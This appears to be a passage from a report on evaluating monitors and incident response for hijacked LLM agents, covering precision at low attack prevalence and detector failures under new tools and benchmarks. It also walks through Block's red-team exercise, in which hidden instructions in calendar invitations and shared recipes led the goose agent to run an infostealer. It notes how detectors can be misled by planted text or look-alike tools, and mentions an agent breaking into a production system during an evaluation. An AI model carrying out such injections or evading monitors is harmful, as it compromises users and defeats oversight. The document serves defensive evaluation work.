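Attacks are probably far rarer in real use than in tests of a monitor. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant work.

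The share of attacks matters because it affects precision, the share of alerts that are right. If $\pi$ is the prevalence (the share of sessions that contain a successful attack), $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are attacked and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all sessions that are harmless but flagged.

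Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent traces, and calculated what would happen if attacks were rare. One detector weighs up which tools the agent called and simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. It caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless traces. At a prevalence of 2%, a thousand sessions contain 20 attacks and 980 harmless sessions. The detector would flag about 15 of the attacks and 188 of the harmless sessions:

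$$\frac{0.02\times 0.771}{0.02\times 0.771 + 0.98\times 0.192} \approx 7.6\%.$$

That is about 12 false alerts for every true one. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need 34 hours to find those 15 attacks, and the other five would not trigger an alert.

The same detector looks much better on a test set with many attacks, as the formula shows.

| Prevalence | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
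|---|---|---|
| 86% (highest share in the audit) | 96% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 16% (lowest share in the audit) | 43% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 249 |

Nobody knows the true prevalence for most organisations, and the 2% is only an example. The lower rows are more realistic than the upper ones, because an organisation where 16% of agent sessions were successfully attacked would presumably switch its agents off.

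When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching more attacks does. If this detector caught every attack, its precision at 2% prevalence would still be under 10%. Halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 14%.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked trace higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares one attacked trace with one harmless trace, it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds good, but a reader couldn't tell from it that there were 12 false alerts. The table compares this detector with others on the same AgentDrift traces.

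| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Features of behaviour and tools called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Features of behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text of the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
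| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The detector that reads the full text appears to have solved the problem, but its success did not survive a change of data.

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes 12,536 traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents: 5,536 successful attacks, 4,000 ordinary harmless traces and two further groups of 1,500 each. One of these groups consists of failed attacks, in which the agent reads an injection and refuses to follow it. Without this group, a detector could score well just by flagging hostile text, without checking whether the agent obeyed it.

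The other group contains hard negatives, which are harmless traces that look suspicious. In one, an agent summarises an email thread that contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and its summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both details would fit an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company and every action serves the user's request. In an attacked trace, by contrast, a banking agent looks up loan fees, the result includes a fake policy about a security check, and the agent adds an outside address that resembles the bank's own as a payee. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the task is and whom the user deals with. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a language model check the traces' labels, it mistook hard negatives for attacks.

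The detector in the worked example flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. The 7.6% precision comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless traces were hard negatives, and a different mix would have changed it.

### New tools and new data

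Organisations often add tools to their agents, so Abbasi and colleagues also tested how detectors handled tools missing from their training data. During testing, they replaced a growing share of the tool names with a placeholder for an unknown tool. With every name visible, the detector that used the order of tool calls did best, the one that counted which tools the agent called came second, and the one that used only behaviour came last. With every name hidden, the ranking was reversed. The switch happened when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

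| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Features of behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Features of behaviour and tools called | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Features of behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 |

False alarms increased too. The order-of-calls detector flagged 4.5% of harmless traces when all the tools were known and 73.7% when none were. Its training data contained no unknown tools, so it had never learned how to interpret the placeholder that stood for them, and in the test the placeholder made harmless traces look more like attacks. But when Abbasi and colleagues hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid in the test.

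The size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. AgentDrift's five domains share no tools, so moving between them is unusually abrupt. In a similar experiment on AgentDojo, the detector that counted tools did not consistently perform worse than the one that used only behaviour.

Abbasi and colleagues did not test tool squatting, but their results suggest two ways it could affect a detector. A look-alike with a new name may raise an alarm only because the detector handles all unfamiliar tools badly. If the look-alike copies a familiar name, a detector that checks names but not servers will treat it as the genuine tool. A red team that tests a trace detector with a look-alike should therefore also add a harmless new tool, to check whether the detector is reacting to the deception or only to the novelty.

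Changing the benchmark hurt detection more than changing the tools did. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. The full-text detector fell from 0.999 to 0.520. The same types of detector reached between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks are not especially hard to detect.

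The text detector had mostly learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless traces and 5% of attacked ones because of how a language model happened to write them. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the traces with a successful attack and in none of the harmless ones. Searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, but it would fail against an attacker who used different words. More generally, cues that an attacker can write are unreliable because the attacker can change them.

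AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did much better. At each step, a language model is given the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and checks whether the latest action serves an aim that did not come from the user. AlignmentCheck flags a trace if the model flags any step. In this test, the model was given the tool calls but not the tool results. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. It may have done better because checking whether an action serves the user is a more direct test for an attack than looking for familiar patterns, but the experiment can't confirm this.

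Most of the monitor's alerts would still be false. With the open model, it flagged 90.0% of the successful attacks and 17.3% of the harmless traces, for a precision of only 9.6% at 2% prevalence. With Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, for a precision of 32.0%. Sonnet's precision is more than three times as high, even though the two versions have almost equal AUROCs. The test had only 392 harmless traces, so the 95% interval for Sonnet's precision is wide, from 20.3% to 59.1%. On AgentDrift, Sonnet 5.5 did worse than the open model, with a precision of 5.4%, so choosing the commercial model does not reliably solve the problem either.

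These figures apply to AlignmentCheck's prompt, not to LlamaFirewall as a company would install it. Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt on finished traces and left out the component that screens incoming text. They also warn that the AgentDojo results may overstate the prompt's performance, because Meta had used that benchmark to evaluate it.

### Including harmless sessions in the exercise

A red-team exercise with only attacks can measure a monitor's recall but not its false alarms. In the invented museum example, defenders received alerts in 130 of the 200 attack runs against version B, a recall of 65%. A monitor that raised an alert in every session would have had 100% recall.

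King and colleagues tested the default rules of Falco, an open-source program that watches Linux systems for suspicious activity. The rules flagged every attacked session but also every harmless one, so detection would have looked perfect if the test had included only attacked sessions. Falco's rules are designed for servers, where programs rarely open a command shell, read certain system files or write hidden temporary files. The coding agent did all of this as part of its normal work.

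Measuring a detector's false-positive rate requires ordinary sessions, not just failed attacks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a detector for attacks on agents' stored memories. The researchers first measured its false-positive rate on sessions in which a defence had stopped an attack. They then ran 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, in which the memories held only information such as meeting times and contact details, and the detector flagged 41.2% of these sessions. On harmless sessions, it raised an alert whenever the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message, which is normal for an assistant.

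Testers also need to decide in advance how to count alerts about failed attacks. Abbasi and colleagues score failed attacks separately from successful attacks and harmless sessions. With the open model, AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of 4,987 failed attacks on AgentDojo. These are false alerts for a team that wants to find compromised sessions, but they are useful to a team that wants to know who is trying to attack it.

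The harmless part of an exercise should include unusual work as well as routine work. The staff who run the agents can probably suggest good cases, such as a real request to change a password, the first payment to a new supplier, or a security update that deletes old files. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector from the AgentDrift team, shows why testers should read the false alarms as well as count them. The detector raised 14 in one test, 12 of them with scores above 0.99. Raising the threshold would have removed few of them without also missing attacks. Six came from web agents, where visits to outside websites resembled data theft, and six from coding agents doing routine maintenance. The system's owner could give the detector a list of approved websites, which would help more than changing the threshold.

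### How much a small test can show

The tests of AEGIS included harmless work but were very small. It caught all four kinds of attack, in three out of three trials each, and raised no alerts during six harmless workflows with 42 actions between them. A perfect score on so few cases is compatible with many true rates. If all $n$ attacks in a test are caught, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for recall is the value of $R$ that solves

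$$R^n = 0.025.$$

For $n=4$ this is about 40%, so a monitor that misses more than half of all attacks could pass this test by chance. The same calculation for false alarms gives an upper limit of about 46% of workflows. At 2% prevalence, the monitor's precision could be anywhere from below 2% to 100%, depending on where its true rates fall within these two ranges.

Counting the 12 trials and the 42 actions instead would make these ranges misleadingly narrow, because each attack was simply repeated three times and the actions within one workflow resemble each other. Even the wide ranges assume that the four attacks are a random sample of those AEGIS would face, which they are not. In a separate experiment, Li, Niu and colleagues switched off four of the monitor's checks one at a time, and each time AEGIS missed only the attack that matched the missing check. A fifth kind of attack might match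 none of these checks. They acknowledge that the result on harmless work does not rule out false alarms, and that AEGIS can only be as good as its list of permitted actions.

A red team can calculate beforehand how many harmless sessions it needs. If 2% of sessions contain attacks, a monitor that catches every attack must still have a false-positive rate of about 2% or less for half its alerts to be correct. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, the team would need about 180 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms. This is realistic because an organisation that uses agents has plenty of ordinary work to record or replay. Varied attacks are much harder to produce, so most exercises will measure recall less precisely than the false-positive rate.

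Abbasi and colleagues give seven recommendations for evaluating trace detectors, which are worth following for other monitors too:

- Report the AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and a measure of ranking quality adjusted for prevalence. Calculate these for stated prevalences, such as 1% to 10%, and include confidence intervals.
- Describe the harmless sessions behind every precision figure. Give the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless session and the recall for each kind of attack.
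- State what share of the tool calls involve familiar tools, and include a test in which many tools are new.
- Set the threshold without looking at the test data, and report how it performs on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
- Compare the detector with a simple one that reads only the text, to see how far the benchmark gives the answer away. Vary any cue that an attacker controls.
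- When testing a detector on a new benchmark, also train one on that benchmark, to check that its attacks can be detected at all. Explain how failed attacks count.
- Test ready-made monitors in the same way, with the decision rule they come with and at a stated prevalence.

Most companies will not train their own detectors, and for them the advice about thresholds matters most. A supplier's default threshold reflects the supplier's data, and thresholds often failed in these experiments when the tools or the benchmark changed. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check the threshold on their own agents' traffic before they trust the alerts. They also tried resetting thresholds automatically to produce a chosen number of alerts. This kept the analysts' workload manageable, but it lowered the order-of-calls detector's recall on unfamiliar tools to between 12% and 27%, so most of those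 attacks would have gone undetected.

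## Testing whether people respond

A monitor's alert limits the damage from an attack only if somebody acts on it. In an exercise against a live organisation, the red team can track whether defenders see the alert, recognise that an attacker has compromised an agent, contain the compromise, trace the cause, restore the system and change the controls. Defenders may do well at one step and badly at the next, so a report that says only that they responded omits most of what its readers need.

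### From the alert to changed controls

Each step leaves its own evidence, and each has a weaker sign that is easy to accept in its place.

| Step | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | A named person opened the alert at a recorded time | The alert reached a queue |
| Recognised | The responder's notes identify the agent and the hostile text or tool | The notes describe ordinary malware or a careless employee |
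| Contained | The attacker's next action fails, and the agent's old credentials no longer work | Someone closed the agent's session |
| Traced | The defenders' own account matches the red team's log | The defenders agree with the red team's explanation |
| Restored | Files, memories and settings match a trusted copy | The agent restarts and answers normally |
| Controls changed | The same attack fails when the red team repeats it | A ticket or a new policy exists |

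Recognition is harder with agents than with most software, because a hijacked agent acts under its own name and with its own permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. A responder who receives an alert about such a payment could easily close it as normal business, and the red team should count that as a failure of recognition even if they saw the alert within minutes.

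For containment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking the credentials of agents and automated processes, blocking outgoing connections, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. These measures work even if responders don't yet know how the attacker got in. The paper also lists what investigators should preserve for tracing, including startup prompts, skills, tool definitions, stored memories and logs kept outside the agent's reach. Tool definitions are especially easy to lose. In Microsoft's finance example, the attacker changed a tool's description after approval and could just as easily change it back, in which case investigators would find a harmless tool and be unable to explain what happened.

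Restoring an agent takes more than clearing its context. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), citing earlier work by Zheng, notes that resetting the message history does not undo changes the agent has already made to its environment. If an agent has paid a forged invoice, the attacker's account will still be among the saved payees after the reset.

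Some of this work can happen automatically. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds a response procedure into the agent's loop. After a tool call, the agent checks the rules that apply to that tool. One example rule covers sensitive files that end up in an unprotected folder. If the agent finds such a file, it deletes the copy, looks for others and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three types of agent, the success rates for detection, repair and prevention of a repeat each exceeded 90%.

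These measures are useful to copy, but the design has a weakness against goal injection: the agent that checks for the incident and repairs it is the one that caused it, and it still has the attacker's text in its context. Deleting the exposed copy also doesn't help if someone has already read it.

The containment time in Huang's guide starts only once someone has identified the weakness. If an alert waits nine hours overnight and the morning shift then isolates the agent in ten minutes, the containment time is ten minutes, even though the attacker had more than nine hours. A red team should therefore record when the harmful action occurred, when the alert fired, when someone first looked at the alert, and when the agent was contained, and report the intervals between them.

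### Whether the defenders know

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of informed and uninformed defenders in red-team exercises on LLM agents. Being informed probably affects some steps more than others.

Advance warning of an exercise should affect the response most at the start. People who expect an exercise watch the queue, and if they know that it concerns agents, they already know much of the diagnosis before the alert arrives. Their response times show how fast the team can be, but not whether an analyst on a normal day, with a dozen false alerts for every true one, would have opened this alert and taken it seriously. An unannounced exercise can test that, provided the red team's activity produces alerts in the normal queue and nobody marks them as part of an exercise.

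An announced drill may or may not test containment well. Someone who knows that managers have approved the exercise may disconnect an important system without hesitating, but in a real incident the same person might spend an hour looking for someone to authorise it. Tracing and restoring depend more on skill, logs and backups, so an announced drill can test them reasonably well and costs less.

An unannounced exercise still needs a few informed people who can stop it, because defenders who believe the attack is real may shut down something that customers depend on. It also helps to ask each responder afterwards when they began to suspect an exercise. If they suspected one immediately, the red team should treat the result as if the exercise had been announced.

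### Operation Pale Fire

Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes an exercise that reached the defenders. The target was goose, Block's open-source agent, which its employees use for coding and other work. Goose gets many of its tools through MCP. The red team wanted to know how attackers could use goose to compromise Block's employees. One success is enough to answer that question, but measuring how reliably the company detects such attacks would have taken many.

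The team looked for extensions that employees commonly used and that brought outside content into the agent's context, and chose one that reads Google Calendar. In the first campaign, the team sent employees calendar invitations from outside the company. The invitations contained hidden instructions for the agent. If an employee asked goose what was on the calendar that day, the instructions would lead it to download and run a program. After consulting Block's threat-intelligence staff, the team modelled the program on a common infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords and other data.

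Google limited the team to about 50 invitations a day. Earlier tests had not revealed the limit because it doesn't apply to invitations within an organisation. After roughly five days, no agent had contacted the team's server.

Block gives several reasons. Employees could choose from many models from different vendors, and instructions tuned to one model might not work on another. The same model could also respond differently from one run to the next, and each employee's context depended on their calendar and which extensions they had enabled. The calendar extension also received a full update during the campaign, after which it often fetched the wrong dates and missed the planted event.

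The server could record only attacks that had nearly succeeded, so the lack of a success in about 250 invitations doesn't show that the models resisted. Many of the agents probably never saw the instructions, as with version A in the museum example.

For the second campaign, the team switched to goose's "recipes", saved workflows that users share. Goose added a recipe's text to the system prompt $p$, where it had more influence over the model than a calendar entry, which had reached the model as an observation $o$. The team hid its instructions in a recipe, invited employees to a video meeting run like an internal training session, and walked the attendees through running the recipe.

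Requests began to reach the server, but the infostealer never ran because a typo in the team's instructions had prevented the agent from downloading it. The employees had done what the attackers wanted, so the defences had not caused the failure. The team soon corrected the typo.

In the third campaign, the team contacted goose's developers through public channels and reported a made-up bug in recipes. An employee ran the recipe while investigating the report, and the infostealer ran on the employee's laptop.

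Shortly after this campaign began, Block's monitoring systems picked up unusual behaviour. The company's detection and response team investigated and isolated the affected environment, then worked with the red team to reconstruct the whole sequence, from the agent's prompt to the activity on the laptop.

Several changes followed:

- Employees' main calendars now show outside invitations only if the sender is known or the employee has interacted with the invitation.
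- Goose displays a recipe's instructions when a user loads it.
- Goose removes the kind of hidden text that the red team had used.
- The developers added a first version of a prompt-injection detector.
- The defenders improved their logging and the matching of agent behaviour to events on the machine, and added steps for AI incidents to their response instructions.

Displaying recipe instructions seems the most valuable of these changes, because it helps even against hostile recipes that conceal nothing. But users still have to read the instructions and notice that something is wrong. Block doesn't report repeating the attack after the changes, so its account doesn't show how well the new controls work.

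### What one caught theft can support

The exercise shows that one complete attack chain worked, from an outsider's message to malware on an employee's laptop, and that this team caught one simulated theft. One detection in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 2.5%, by the exact calculation used for AEGIS in the previous section.

Block publishes no detection time beyond "shortly" and no detection or false-alarm rate. It doesn't say whether the infostealer had finished running before the isolation, so it's unclear whether the response would have prevented a real theft or only limited what came next. It also doesn't say whether the response team knew about the exercise beforehand.

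The defenders' alert may have had nothing to do with the agent, because the infostealer behaved like malware that security products have long looked for. If the same recipe had told goose to copy documents to an outsider using tools it was already allowed to use, no malicious program would have run on the laptop, and the defenders might never have received an alert. Block concluded that it needed to see more of how agents interact with the machines they run on.

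The earlier campaigns contain a second, weaker hint. Strangers sent invitations to employees for days and ran a fake training session, but Block's account mentions no alert or employee report from that period. Block may have left some out. If there were none, the defenders missed several chances to catch the attack before anything ran.

The joint reconstruction was probably the most useful part for the company, but it is the least informative as a test. The red team knew exactly what it had done, so the result doesn't show whether the defenders could have traced the attack alone. To find out, a red team can withhold its notes until the defenders have written their own account, then compare the two.

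The successful attack depended on persuading an employee who worked on goose, a job that normally includes running recipes that users report as broken. A benchmark of goose alone would have missed this step. A company whose employees never handle strangers' recipes would face a different risk. The exercise doesn't show how much of the attack's success came from the agent's weakness and how much from the persuasiveness of the bug report.

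### Speed and wrong targets

Companies increasingly let AI systems handle some of the response to attacks. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as incident responders in January 2026. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches data and tries to send it out. The responder has 15 steps, in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The attack continues until the responder contains it. The scoring counts only the responder's actions, not what it wrote in its report.

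The table gives the results for 40 episodes per model. The third column follows from the first two.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong target | Wrong target, if it contained anything | Average step of first containment | Containments after checking trusted evidence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
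| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

Barnes calls the second column the false-positive rate. Every episode contains a real attack, and the rate is the share of episodes in which the responder also acted against something innocent. A monitor's false-positive rate, by contrast, comes from harmless sessions. Barnes's rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model would shut down a server when nothing was wrong.

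GPT-5.2 first acted after investigating only 27% of the episode on average, and it usually hit at least one wrong target. It would rank best of the four models on speed alone, but a program that isolated every machine at the first alert would also do well by that measure. Such a program would stop nearly any attack, but it would also halt the company's business. An attacker could exploit a responder that acts this quickly by planting text that blames an important server. Barnes included planted text in the evidence, and the version written to fit the investigation influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of episodes.

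Counting only wrong targets would be just as misleading, because a responder that never acts hits no wrong targets. The third column gives reason to doubt Barnes's description of Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated, meaning that its readiness to act matches the evidence somewhat better. Sonnet hit a wrong target in 72% of the episodes in which it contained something, about as often as DeepSeek. Much of its better overall rate comes from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing. Sonnet also took more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 to act, but had looked at trusted evidence about its target hardly more often.

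The benchmark's combined score hides these differences. It adds a point for each correct containment, subtracts half a point for each wrong one up to a limit, and subtracts nothing if the responder lets the attack run. GPT-5.2 scored 3.07 and Sonnet 2.37. Barnes warns against using this score alone to decide on deployment. An exercise with human defenders should measure at least the time to the first correct containment, the number of wrong targets and the number of attacks that nobody contained. OpenSec measures the time to the first containment attempt, whether or not it is correct.

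OpenSec does not test how anyone responds to a hijacked agent. Its incidents involve compromised user accounts and machines, and the responder has no agent trace to read, no tool to disconnect and no agent credentials to revoke. The evidence is simulated logs, and there is no human baseline. Newer models have replaced all four that were tested, but the lesson about scoring still holds.

Two later benchmarks cover investigation and repair, again for conventional attacks. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised machines, along with security alerts, and asked for a report and a repair plan. No model fully completed the task on any machine. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across finding problems and planning repairs. The models were better at identifying the intrusion (75.4% on average) than the mechanisms that would let the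 attacker return (58.8%), and every model scored lower on planning repairs than on finding problems. A team that relied on such a plan could remove the malware and declare the system restored while the attacker still had a way back in.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI responder finds new evidence or only repeats the alert. Its 794 cases are based on 129 patterns of real incidents. The responder correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, and human analysts have been observed to dismiss 70% to 80%. If people did equally well with alerts about agents, and received twelve false alerts for each true one, they would treat about three harmless sessions as attacks for every real attack. This is another reason to count how often people respond to the wrong target.

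*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary company accounts of an autonomous agent that broke into a production system while pursuing the objective of a security evaluation. Responders used language-model agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, but the safety guardrails of leading models blocked some of the analysis. As far as these accounts go, the attack was not a goal injection, but guardrails could also block anyone who pastes hostile instructions into a commercial model and asks what they do. Defenders can use a drill to find out whether their tools will handle such material.

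### Official guidance

Governments now tell organisations, in fairly general terms, to prepare for compromised agents. The US National Security Agency announced on 30 April that it had joined the Australian centre and four other agencies in releasing the guidance that contains the procurement example (NSA, 2026). The guidance's main recommendation on response, a single line, is that organisations should develop and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". An appendix adds that they should regularly test their response plans and teams.

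For containment, the document also recommends isolating high-risk agents from other systems and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For tracing, it recommends readable records of tool use, logs that agents can't write to, and human review of any request to delete them. For restoring, it recommends keeping earlier versions so that an agent can return to a known good state. ASD's ACSC also lists tool squatting among the risks of third-party components. But the guidance sets no target times and doesn't describe how to run or score an exercise, so an organisation could follow all of it and still not know how fast it would respond.

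Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that responders who can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. A red team can assess the defenders' decisions against this tree. Without one, the testers and defenders may disagree afterwards about whether disconnecting a payment agent for an afternoon was a sound decision or should count as another incident.

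The most detailed official document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It recommends drills that cover detection to reporting, a way to stop agents rapidly, and checks on containment before agents resume work. It also recommends that organisations define both incidents and near-misses. Pale Fire's second campaign would be a good example of a near-miss, since only a typo protected the employees from the malware.

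However, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they concern agents that exceed their instructions on their own. Under a footnote, actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed by the attacker, so they are not the primary cause of what the document calls a control incident. Goal injection instead falls under the agencies' existing definition of a cybersecurity incident.

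When an alert comes in, the trace may show an agent sending a file to a stranger, but the responder can't yet tell whether the cause was a hostile email or the agent's own misjudgement. In both cases the responder should revoke the agent's access first. If the cause was an injection, someone then has to find the hostile text and remove it before other agents read it. If the agent misjudged by itself, there is no such text to find, and a fresh copy of the same agent might do it again. A drill could include one case of each kind, with the same visible action, and record how long the defenders take to tell them apart.

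## What a success rate says about real attacks

An organisation that knows its agent's attack success rate still can't tell how often attackers will compromise the agent. Suppose it runs $N$ sessions a month, the agent reads hostile instructions in a share $h$ of them, and the attack succeeds in a share $s$ of those. The expected number of compromised sessions is

$$N \times h \times s.$$

The product $hs$ is the prevalence that determines how many of a monitor's alerts are right. Most red-team tests estimate only $s$.

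A hypothetical organisation runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, and 2% of attacks on its agent succeed. If one session in 10,000 contains hostile instructions, the agent meets ten attacks a month, and one succeeds about every five months. If attackers then discover the agent and put hostile instructions in one session in 100, it meets 1,000 attacks a month, and 20 succeed. Switching to a model on which attacks succeed a tenth as often would reduce that to two a month, still ten times as many as before the attacks increased.

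No laboratory test can determine $h$. The value of $s$ depends on the attacks, the safeguards around the model, and whether the agent behaves in use as it did in the test, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

### The low rates for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test using 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest with 28 new scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models had no added safeguards, while Anthropic reached GPT-5.6 Sol through its public interface, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place there.

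The card also describes tests with attackers who refine their attacks. The table gives the results for both Claude models with extended thinking on. "Probes" scan tool results, and auto mode adds its tool-call monitor.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | none | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding | 200 | none | 23 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
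| Coding | 200 | probes | 15 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | none | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | none | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing | 10 | auto mode | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time in one test and in 32.5% of scenarios in another. The choice of test made a far bigger difference than the choice between the two models. The coding attacks came from Shade, the automated attacker that Gray Swan also used on Reflection AI's model. Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario.

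Different tests can even rank the same models differently. Gray Swan's fixed attacks had a lower success rate against Claude Mythos 5 (2.6%) than against Claude Sonnet 5 (5.9%). In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A company that relied on the first result to choose a model for a browsing agent would pick the more vulnerable one.

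In the computer-use test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in a single scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

The success rate of zero in the browser test applies only with auto mode on. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses probes, even when the customer leaves auto mode off. Anthropic didn't test probes without auto mode, so the rate for that setting is presumably between zero and 11 scenarios out of 129.

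Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give this result 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When no trial succeeds, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at three divided by the number of trials, or about 2.3% for 129 trials. Each trial was a scenario with ten attempts, so this limit is the share of such scenarios that an attacker with ten tries might win. Dividing three by all 1,290 attempts would give a misleading 0.23%, because the ten attempts in a scenario are not independent. Anthropic also got zero successes with extended thinking switched off, but that run used the same 129 scenarios, so it doesn't double the sample.

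With auto mode on, an attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in one scenario, so the true attack success rate could be as high as about 3.6%. The test therefore can't distinguish the two models when auto mode is on, although they differ widely without it.

The 2.3% figure also holds only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet. Anthropic selected the scenarios and made sure the agent always saw the hostile text. Professional red teamers wrote the attacks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether auto mode was on while they worked. If it was off, this was not an adaptive test of auto mode. Zero successes in these scenarios also doesn't rule out successful attacks in other settings, such as those on Opus 5 reported in August 2026.

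As in the Arena, some features of these tests make the model look worse than it would in real use. Anthropic calls the conditions "deliberately permissive" because the attacker works directly on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker risks exposure with each failure. The figures are also dated, since Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

### Many successes from one attack

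One attack can produce many successes, as the near-identical texts in the Arena suggested. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tried AgentDojo's standard attack text on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, changing only the attacker's goal, and it succeeded in 98 scenarios. A developer who taught the model to ignore that one text might prevent all 98 successes.

They therefore propose reporting coverage next to the success rate:

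$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{techniques with at least one successful attack}}{\text{techniques in the catalogue}}.$$

The PIATLAS catalogue has six classes of attack, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It sorts attacks by how their text is constructed, not by the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrives. Rewording an attack that has already succeeded therefore adds nothing to coverage.

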